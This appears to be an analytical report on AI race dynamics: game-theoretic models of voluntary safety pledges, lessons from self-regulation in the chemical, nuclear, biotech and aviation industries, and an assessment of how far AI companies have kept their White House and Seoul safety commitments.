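Most of the AI companies' pledges carry no formal penalty for breaking them. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) examines whether pledges with penalties could work better. It uses evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy whoever is doing well rather than calculate the best strategy.

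Their starting point is a race between pairs of developers. Safe development is slower and costs more. Unsafe development is faster but may end in a setback that wipes out the developer's winnings. If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, their formulas give three zones:

- Below a 33% chance of a setback, developers are better off as a group if they all take the risk, and they do.
- Between 33% and 78%, they would be better off if they were all safe, but most end up unsafe.
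- Above 78%, they are better off safe, and they learn to be safe.

Only the middle zone needs intervention. A rule that punished all risk-taking would help there, but it would also discourage useful risk-taking when the danger is low. Regulators often cannot tell in advance which zone a new technology is in.

Han and colleagues therefore let developers choose whether to pledge to be safe. Developers that refuse can take risks without punishment, but others then know not to rely on them. If a developer pledges and then cheats, either the other party to the agreement or an outside institution slows it down as a penalty. These pledges produced good outcomes in all three zones. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), an overview of this work, reports the same result but notes that the models allow only completely safe or completely unsafe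 behaviour.

The penalty is essential because one strategy in the model is to pledge safety and cheat every time. Without a penalty, a cheat facing an honest partner would be in the same position as an unsafe developer facing a safe one in the original race, apart from any cost of pledging, which both would pay. Cheating would therefore spread in the middle zone just as unsafe development did. A chance of getting caught can also deter developers, and *To regulate or not* (2019) included one in the original model as a simple form of regulation.

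There are two reasons to be careful about applying this to AI companies. An AI company has no obvious way to slow down a rival that breaks a promise, so the penalty would probably have to come from a government or a joint body. The model also measures what is best for the group only by the developers' gains and losses. If a setback could hurt millions of other people, the range in which all developers should be free to take risks would be much smaller.

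### Is it better to know what rivals are doing?

Most proposals for restraint ask companies to be more open. But *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early paper modelling an AI race, suggests that some kinds of openness could be dangerous. In its model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Chance determines each team's capability, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.

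The winner's AI then works with a probability equal to its safety level, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a success is worth 1 to the winner. A success is worth less to the losers the more hostile the teams are to each other. If hostility is 0, they do not mind who wins, and if it is 1, they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

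Suppose there are two teams with maximum hostility, and capability can range from 0 to 2. The formulas then give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know about capabilities | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nothing, even about their own | 0% |
| Their own only | 33% |
| Everyone's | 42% |

The danger increases because a leader who can see how close the second team is takes only as much care as its lead allows. At maximum hostility, a team 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster if it wins. A team at least 1 ahead can be completely safe without falling behind. When all capabilities are known, halving the hostility cuts the overall chance of disaster from 42% to 23%, while adding a third team instead raises it to 53%.

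The result has exceptions. When hostility is low and capability matters little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capabilities than only their own. Complete ignorance is still never worse than either alternative.

This finding concerns knowledge of rivals' capabilities, not of their safety measures. Each team in the model can work out how careful the others will be, whereas real companies have to guess. In an assurance game, though not in a prisoner's dilemma, evidence that a rival is holding back can persuade a company to do the same. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

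In practice, it is difficult for a company to show that it has kept its promises without revealing how capable its model is. If it publishes a test showing that the model cannot help build a biological weapon, it also tells its rivals something about the model's capabilities. One way round this is to let an outside evaluator see the full results and publish only whether the company did what it promised.

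Secrecy is not always safer, even about capabilities. Armstrong and his colleagues assume that each team chooses its safety level once, so no team can respond to what it later learns. Fudenberg and Koh let companies respond and find that hidden progress usually makes pacing harder. If a company can develop a model internally for months before anyone notices, it can build a lasting lead before its rival reacts. At moderate levels of risk, pacing therefore works only if the delay between developing a model and revealing it is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten this delay.

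Companies could go further and share the research itself. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers an ideal case in which every company publishes its capability findings at once. No company can then get ahead, and each one's research adds to a danger they all share equally, so they slow to the pace they would have agreed on together. But in practice companies publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

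### How a rival's refusal undoes restraint

The most obvious cost of slowing down alone is lost revenue. In the small example, the slow company's income falls from 50 to 20 and its rival's rises from 50 to 80. Investors add to the pressure to keep going. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public when their chief executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, and AI stocks fell the following week. Martin thinks the market's reaction gives them a strong incentive to continue even if they sincerely want to slow down.

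A company that falls behind could also lose staff. There is little direct evidence of this at frontier companies, and some researchers might prefer a more cautious employer. But Askell and colleagues point out that the first company to develop a technology can secure scarce hardware, data and research talent before others do. A slower company would then have fewer people and chips for its next model and for the safety work it slowed down to do.

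A company that slows down may also lose influence. Amodei's race to the top works best for a leading company, so fewer rivals may copy one that holds back for long enough. The risk is real, but it also gives a company that wants to keep going a convenient argument for almost any increase in speed.

Finally, some of the risk moves to the rivals. Gan tries to quantify this with a model of the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In it, three companies each choose how much of their computing power to devote to making their AI more capable.

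| What the companies do | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 18 months | 75% |
| One slows almost to a stop, two race | Varies by company | 57% |
| All follow a common rule, with a delay of at most 12 months | 30 months | 47% |
| All follow a common rule with no limit on the delay | 69 months | 6% |

Restraint by one company achieves about 27% of what the same restraint would achieve if it bound all three companies. The rivals slow down a little, cutting the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50% to 35%, but most of the improvement comes from the restrained company. Gan's formula implies that if the rivals had not reacted, the chance of catastrophe would still have fallen to about 61%.

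Rivals might also react by speeding up. In Gan's model, they slow down if winning the race is worth a great deal compared with what a company keeps whether or not it wins, because their improved chances give them more to protect. If winning is worth less, they compete harder with each other. The more companies there are, the more winning has to be worth for them to slow down.

Gan calls his calibration illustrative, so these percentages are not forecasts. The 75% starting risk comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Surveys of AI researchers that he cites give median estimates of 5% to 10%, though for different conditions. When he starts from 25%, the common rule still reduces the risk to 3.8%. But if the starting risk is below about 12%, his model cannot explain why companies would race as fast as he assumes.

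The models also disagree about whether each company adds its own share of the danger or the leader creates nearly all of it. Gan assumes that each of three equally fast companies contributes a third, so one company can remove up to a third of the hazard by itself. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the most capable company affects the current risk, so a company in second place does not reduce it by slowing down. Gan's assumption seems more reasonable for accidents inside a company, since each company has its own systems that can go wrong. Fudenberg and Koh's is closer to the truth for misuse, because criminals need only one sufficiently capable model with weak safeguards.

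Safety measures can also lead careful companies to take more risk. Gan models a case in which every company raises the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, for instance because of the audits in the White House accord. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%, but the companies respond to the lower danger by developing AI faster, which cancels part of the benefit. The accord does not limit how fast companies develop AI, so in his model it does not slow the race.

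### Is the race overstated?

All of these models assume that being ahead is valuable, which may be less true than AI companies think. Askell and colleagues note that companies that enter a market later can benefit from the leader's research, learn what customers want, and face clearer regulation. Some studies of other industries find that these advantages often outweigh those of being first. The competition may also go on for a long time without a final winner, and today's leader can lose its place next year.

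If several companies can do well, slowing down costs less. Suppose that in the small example the fast company earns 60 and the slow one 40, instead of 80 and 20. Slowing down alone then costs 10 instead of 30. Mutual restraint becomes stable once L exceeds about 59, and slowing down alone becomes worthwhile once L exceeds about 333. A loss of 100 no longer produces a prisoner's dilemma, and with a loss of 500 a company does better by slowing down whatever its rival does.

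The size of the winner's advantage also matters in models of races between countries. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, gives the loser of a safe race a payoff of 1 minus the winner's advantage. If that advantage is small, coming second in a safe race is nearly as good as winning, and much better than a disaster.

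Safety can also be profitable. Customers may pay more for a product they trust, and a company that releases an unsafe one can lose its reputation, face lawsuits and bring stricter regulation on the whole industry. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they do not generally compete by cutting safety. Askell and her colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, liability and customers make unsafe drugs too costly to sell.

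They expect these pressures to be weaker in AI. Customers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, and many of the people it could harm are not customers. A business that buys an AI model will probably notice if the model leaks confidential data, but has little reason to pay extra for protection against a biological attack on someone else. Courts also cannot make a company pay more in damages than it has.

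An accident at one AI company could hurt all of them, because the public may not distinguish between them and governments may restrict them all. Each company therefore has a reason to want its rivals to be careful, but a weaker reason to be careful itself, since its rivals bear part of the harm from its accidents. In Gan's model, each of the three companies takes into account only a third of the danger it creates.

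Companies can race even when there is no finish line, because those that are close together have a reason to speed up just to avoid falling behind. Askell and colleagues cite research suggesting that such races tend to end with one dominant company. But they warn against assuming that companies care only about profit, because that assumption can be self-fulfilling. In the example with L at 500, both companies would be better off if both went slow, but a company will go fast if it thinks there is less than a 21% chance that its rival will go slow, and so will a rival that thinks the same way.

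## When has self-regulation worked in other industries?

In Han and colleagues' model, a pledge with no penalty for breaking it attracts developers that promise to be safe and then cheat. The American chemical industry adopted a similar pledge in 1989, and researchers have measured the results. Nuclear power, biology and aviation have also tried self-regulation, with very different results.

### Chemicals: a code without a penalty

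In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Most Americans did not distinguish between chemical companies, and the share with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's main trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) describes how the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme worked. Its six codes listed over 100 management practices but didn't specify what results companies had to achieve. A member had to keep reducing its waste, but by no set amount, and a programme to use less office paper could count. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. The association could expel a persistent offender but had never done so, and one of its board members called the approach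 a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Part of the reason no company had been expelled was that antitrust law often limits how far competitors can punish each other.

American factories must report their emissions of toxic chemicals to the government. King and Lenox used the reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect for its size and branch of the industry.

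Companies with higher emissions than their peers were more likely to be members, as were large and well-known companies, which had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. After the programme began, members reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members, relative to others in the same branch. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but the annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members after 1990, compared with about 2 among members.

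King and Lenox think some companies joined Responsible Care for protection, because membership made a careless company look like a careful one and eased the pressure on it to improve. But when they looked at how companies changed after joining or leaving, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. Few companies joined or left, so this test was weak. They therefore have better evidence that Responsible Care failed to speed up its members' improvement than that it slowed it down.

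Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, object that companies struggling to reduce pollution may join to get help, which would make the programme look worse than it is. To account for this, they predicted membership from pressures on a company's other plants. For example, if local politics forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Dow has more reason to join, but its Louisiana plant does not become cleaner as a direct result. The version published in 2013 still found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants.

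The programme seems to have worked better for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimate that membership cut them by 69.3%, though another of their methods gives a reduction less than a quarter as large. The programme may have done better here because an explosion is very expensive for the company that has it, so advice on preventing one is worth following even if nobody checks, whereas much of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people.

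The association tried to remedy this with outside certification. In 2002 it said it had replaced the codes with a new management system, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), and it made certification compulsory from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) compared members with non-members at 821 plants before and after the change and found no discernible effect on emissions, although preliminary results from Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) had shown a fall in emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities.

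One likely reason is that a certifier can confirm that a company has a management system without requiring it to emit less. The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, reports in *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) that its members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. That figure doesn't show how much they would have cut without the programme.

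Responsible Care did help the industry in another way. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that after the programme began, an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others. This benefits careful companies, but it also gives them less reason to police careless ones.

### Nuclear power: inspection by rivals, with a regulator behind it

Before 1979, many American utility executives saw a nuclear plant as just another power station and left its operation to others in the company, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*. In March of that year, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By December the utilities had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another.

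The political scientist Joseph Rees interviewed well over a hundred people for his history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other*. The title describes the utilities' situation, in which a serious accident at any one plant could turn the public and the government against all of them.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) writes standards that go beyond the law. Around 2010, its inspection teams each had about 20 people, many of them on loan from other utilities, and spent two weeks at each site every two years. INPO then graded the plant from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year it gathered the utilities' chief executives in a private room and told them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant had scored 4 had to explain why on the spot.

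If a member does not respond, INPO can go to the member's chief executive, then to its board, and can finally suspend its membership, according to the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), part of which INPO wrote. INPO also gives its evaluations to the utilities' joint insurer, which has charged lower premiums to plants with good grades. A utility that left INPO would risk losing its insurance.

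INPO took time to build this authority. According to a presentation published by CSIS, some members challenged INPO in its first five years, and the industry responded by making it stronger. The best-known test was the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984, INPO inspectors reported serious problems there, including staff asleep at work, and followed up with more inspections and letters. The problems continued until 1987, when the NRC, which Rees described as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" (quoted in King and Lenox), ordered the plant to shut. INPO then condemned the owner's recovery plan so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs. Pressure from other utilities had achieved little for more than two years, but it was very effective once the government had closed the plant.

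American reactors have become much safer to run. They have far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns than in the 1980s, and by one count radiation accident rates fell to a sixth of their earlier level. It is hard to say how much of this INPO achieved, partly because the NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also point out that when nearly every company in an industry joins at once, there are no non-members to compare them with.

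In 1996 the Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* described major safety problems that the nuclear industry had left unresolved for years, and concluded that the industry could not be trusted to regulate itself. Members must keep INPO's reports confidential. This probably makes plant staff more candid, but it means the public has to take much of INPO's success on trust.

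### Biology: a pause that held and a check that leaks

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Some worried that a bacterium carrying new genes could escape from a laboratory and spread disease. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One could have made bacteria resistant to antibiotics or able to produce toxins, and the other involved DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause tumours.

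About 150 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to decide what should follow the moratorium. They replaced most of it with graded precautions, under which riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside. At first, scientists who ignored the precautions risked only their colleagues' disapproval. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made the precautions a condition of its grants, so a laboratory that broke them could lose its funding.

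No one is known to have broken the moratorium. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* credits the conference with doing much to stop research from getting ahead of safety. The moratorium gave scientists time to agree on precautions, but it is less clear that it prevented any harm. The experiments turned out to be less dangerous than many had feared, and the NIH began relaxing its rules within a few years.

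The pause also required fairly little sacrifice. It covered a few kinds of experiment for several months, and the scientists who waited risked losing a discovery rather than a market. The NIH's conditions did not bind companies that paid for their own research, although many of those companies said they would follow the conditions.

Companies that make DNA to order face more commercial pressure. A customer could order pieces of a dangerous virus and assemble them, so in 2009 several leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Its members agreed to check each order against a database of dangerous sequences and to verify the customer's identity. Each company does its own screening, and the consortium's main sanction is to expel a member.

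The consortium has said that its members hold about 80% of the market. That share would be a success for most industry standards, but someone planning an attack needs only one supplier that does not screen. Screening also takes time and money, so a supplier that skips it can charge less. In a test that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made public in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. The researchers had disguised their orders, so the result partly reflects screening that was too easy to fool.

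### Aviation: when the company checks itself for the regulator

In 2010 Airbus announced a more fuel-efficient version of its A320. Boeing, its only large rival, was in danger of losing major customers, so it put new engines on its existing 737 rather than design a new aircraft. It also promised airlines that pilots of older 737s could fly the new 737 MAX without expensive simulator training.

The 737 MAX's engines changed how the aircraft handled, and Boeing added software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set the rules for approving such a system but had authorised Boeing employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents reported possible undue pressure. Boeing also failed to tell the FAA officials responsible for pilot training that it had made the software considerably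 more powerful.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the plane, and the US grounding lasted 20 months. Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiracy to defraud the FAA, and its total losses were many times larger.

Homeland Security Newswire treats this as a case of self-regulation failing under competitive pressure, although strictly speaking it was government regulation with much of the checking handed to the manufacturer. It still shows that even the prospect of an enormous loss may not make a company careful. Boeing had every reason to avoid a crash, but its managers faced a deadline and a rival every day, and few of them took the possibility of a crash seriously.

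### The conditions for success

In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says that effective programmes discipline members through outside pressure or the threat of regulation, check compliance impartially, and have a forum for negotiating new rules. The cases above suggest slightly different criteria, and frontier AI meets only some of them.

| Case | Few members? | Does one accident hurt all? | Can a checker see what members do? | Real sanction? | Can a government step in? |
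|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | No, 130 to 160 in the 1990s | Yes, though less after it began | Emissions yes, other conduct poorly | No | Yes |
| Nuclear operators | Yes, 26 utilities in 2010 | Yes | Yes, but in confidence | Yes | Yes, it can close a plant |
| Recombinant DNA | Fairly few laboratories | Yes, through public alarm | Partly, through publication | From 1976, loss of grants | Yes |
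| Gene synthesis | No, and some never joined | Probably | Poorly | Weak | Partly, and not worldwide |
| 737 MAX | One manufacturer | No, Airbus gained | Yes, but Boeing employed many of the checkers | Yes, after the crashes | Yes, but it acted late |
| Frontier AI | Yes, if only the leaders count | Partly | Poorly | Rarely | Partly |

**Number of members.** A handful of American AI companies could meet in one room, as the utilities' executives do, but they could not make commitments for Chinese developers or for anyone who has already downloaded an open-weight model. On misuse, the AI industry resembles gene synthesis, where one careless supplier can undo much of the others' work.

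A disaster at one AI company could bring strict rules for all of them. But AI companies can also take customers from a rival that has an accident, as Airbus could from Boeing, so they may expect to gain from a rival's small accident and lose only from a large one. When US nuclear utilities set up INPO, their self-regulatory body, they usually could not gain this way because each had its own territory.

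**Visibility.** The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) relies on engineers from one utility to inspect another. AI companies would be unlikely to let a rival's staff examine how they train their models, which is one reason to use embedded evaluators from outside the industry. Inspectors also need something to measure. Reactor operators can count emergency shutdowns and radiation doses, but AI developers have no agreed measure of how close a model came to causing a catastrophe. If auditors check only whether a company has the right procedures, the results may be as disappointing as those of certification in the chemical industry.

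**Sanctions.** No industry body can yet suspend an AI company, and AI companies don't need a joint insurer to operate. Antitrust law could also restrict how rivals punish one another, as it did in the chemical industry.

An American nuclear plant needs a federal licence, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can order it to shut down. The United States has no comparable licence for training a frontier model. Some laws now let authorities fine developers, and the idea of making companies enforce their own rules under a regulator's supervision has a long history. But Homeland Security Newswire reports that President Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown, which makes the threat of government intervention less convincing.

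Nuclear power also had two advantages that AI companies may lack. A reactor that runs without emergencies produces more electricity, so much of what INPO recommends pays for itself. Reactor designs also change slowly, so a lesson from one plant stays useful at others for decades. An AI company can make money from a model that nobody fully understands, and its engineers move on to a different model within months.

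INPO's success is therefore better evidence that companies can learn to handle a dangerous technology carefully than that they can agree to develop it more slowly. The utilities inspected one another's reactors but did not ask one another to stop building them. Of these cases, only the biologists' moratorium involved a voluntary halt to research. It lasted about seven months and came before there was much money in the field.

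## Have AI companies kept their voluntary commitments?

King and Lenox could check the chemical industry's promises because American factories had to report their toxic emissions. Nobody has collected comparable data on AI companies, so researchers mostly rely on what the companies publish about themselves. They have looked most closely at the promises companies made to the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

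### The White House commitments

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined them in September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies said they would follow the commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force. The White House did not set up a way to check whether they did.

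*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no tests. The commitment on societal risks, for example, became four tests: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. The researchers searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave it a point for each test the documents showed it had met. Two researchers scored every case separately and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

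| Commitment | Tests | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Attack its own models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming) | 3 | 35% |
| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Protect model weights from theft | 3 | 17% or 23% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Mark AI-generated sound and images | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on what models can and cannot do | 7 | 64% |
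| Research societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Use AI on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

(There are two figures for model weights because Palantir gets zero in the study's text but full marks in its tables.)

The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

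Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. The extra two months probably don't explain this, since both groups had more than 15 months to publish something. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The Forum publishes technical guidance that may have helped its members, but the commitments also suited these companies best. For example, a promise to guard model weights means little to a company that mostly uses other developers' models.

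### What do these scores measure?

The scores measure how well each company has documented its conduct, but only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, was a promise to publish anything. A company that protects its model weights well but says nothing about it gets zero. It may have good reason to say nothing, because a detailed account of its defences could help a thief.

The companies' replies suggest that some of the zeros are wrong, or at least disputed. *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?* (Miller, 2024) reported in November, a month before the study's cut-off, that all seven original signatories said they had both their own staff and outsiders test new systems before release. Yet Amazon, Microsoft and Inflection scored zero for external testing. Anthropic told Miller that Pfizer and a cancer institute were using Claude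 in their work on cancer, but it scored zero for supporting research on society's greatest challenges. Perhaps a customer's project should not count as the company's own support for research, but the commitments are too vague to settle this.

A company can also get points for very little. Half of the signatories didn't make models that produce sound or images, so they automatically passed the tests on marking such content. The eight that did make them averaged 84%. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company did other things that undermined them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

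The researchers did reject some of the companies' claims. Meta said that publishing material about its models met the commitment to share information, but the researchers counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce pointed to its scheme for rewarding people who find security flaws, but did not specify that it covered the company's AI systems.

A high score also doesn't show that the commitments changed a company's behavior. OpenAI might have tested its models just as thoroughly without a promise to the White House. Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, said in September 2024 that companies had kept their promise to publish a model card, a report on a model's tests and performance, with each major new system. But companies were already publishing such reports before 2023.

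### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments were more specific and set the opening of the Paris summit, on 10 February 2025, as the deadline for safety frameworks. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, explain how it would keep risks below them, and say what it would do if a model crossed one. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not reduce the risk enough. It could change its approach later if it published its reasons.

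Only four companies had published a framework by September 2024, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*. The four late signatories, Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined just days before the Paris summit, as MLex (2025) reported. A later list from METR, together with the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed, shows what the twenty companies produced:

| Result | Companies |
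|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Published something narrower | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI on its devices) |
| Published no framework | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Not all twelve were on time. An earlier version of METR's list shows only a draft from xAI and nothing from Nvidia. The Midas Project (2025), a technology watchdog, graded the sixteen original signatories shortly after the deadline. It found that ten, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not met every part of the promise. Six got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-.

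The documents are weak where the Seoul commitments were most demanding. Companies had agreed that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because the companies set thresholds using words such as "severe" without explaining how to measure them. Most companies also used phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development, and did not make clear who would make the final decision. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

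Overall, the frameworks scored between 8% (Cohere) and 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. The criteria come from practices in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, which have had decades to develop them. The Seoul text did not demand all of these practices, so the scores do not measure how fully companies kept their Seoul promises. But a company that matched the best existing framework on each criterion would score 54%, so most could do much better without inventing anything.

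A company also earns points for describing a process, even if the process is poor or the company doesn't follow it. Stelling and colleagues also disclose a possible conflict of interest. SaferAI, the organisation where they did the work, helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

### Are companies getting better or worse?

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers safety practices broadly, including whether companies keep some of their voluntary commitments. For this summer edition, the institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using 37 indicators in six areas, and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4 and an F 0. The scores below are compared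 with those from the previous winter's edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Summer grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F |
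| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | – | 0.33 | F |

Seven of the eight companies in both editions got lower scores, and their average fell from 1.56 to 1.39. Most of the decline came from xAI, which also stopped answering the survey, and DeepSeek. The three leaders' scores hardly changed, but OpenAI's grade dropped from C+ to C because a 0.03 decrease put its score below the C+ cutoff. The institute had added one new expert and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, so small changes in score between the editions are weak evidence that a company's practices changed.

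A panel less worried about catastrophic AI risk might have given higher grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned on such risk and that several of its experts share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight models, whose users can add the safety controls they need, and that a few companies deciding in private what is safe is itself a risk. That is a fair point about who should control AI, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has not published the framework it promised in Seoul.

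Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only how much developers disclose about their models. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) collects reports on one leading model from each of 13 companies. Seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Meta, submitted their own reports, and the Stanford team prepared the other six, including Anthropic's. The average score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Some of the drop comes from new questions and newly covered companies.

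IBM scored highest in the Stanford index, with 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, with 14. But IBM is also one of the companies that did not publish a full safety framework after Seoul, so a company can be very open about how it builds its models without saying what would make it stop building them.

### Promises that outsiders can check

Some promises are specific enough to check without a scoring system. Four leading developers agreed at the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not yet given the British government's testing institute the promised access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Access later improved, and by November 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI had told Miller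 that the British and American institutes tested their newest models before launch.

#### OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work on controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. The company said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this problem over four years. This was a more serious promise than most, because researchers need chips to run experiments and OpenAI could have used the same chips to build products.

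The team lasted less than a year. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get the computing power it needed. Fortune then reported, citing about six people familiar with the matter, that the team never received close to 20% and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

Altman answered in August 2024 that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company. This repeats the original promise's 20% figure but covers much more. Work to stop ChatGPT from giving harmful answers could count as a safety effort, although it contributes little to controlling a superintelligent system. On the other hand, the new commitment could provide far more computing power if it means 20% of OpenAI's growing total rather than 20% of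 what it had in July 2023.

The four years do not end until July 2027, so OpenAI could argue that it still has time. But the original promise was to a particular line of research, and OpenAI closed the team responsible for it, so it is hard to believe that the company kept the promise as people understood it. Outsiders cannot be sure without figures on how OpenAI divides its chips.

#### Late and missing safety reports

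The White House signatories had promised to report on the safety of all significant new models they released to the public. In 2025 several companies published such reports late or not at all.

- **Google** made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but published its model card about three weeks later. It said the first release was experimental. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and the company replied that it was meeting them.
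- **OpenAI** released GPT-4.1 in April without a safety report. It said the model was not a frontier model and therefore did not need one.
- **xAI** released Grok 4 in July without a model card, despite a commitment in its framework to share evaluation results, as Stelling and colleagues note. An adviser to xAI said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. It published a model card in August.

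The text of the commitments gives OpenAI's reply some support. The July 2023 version applied to models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, and the September version applied to models more powerful than the company's own best. OpenAI already had stronger models than GPT-4.1, so the later wording may not have required it to report on that model.

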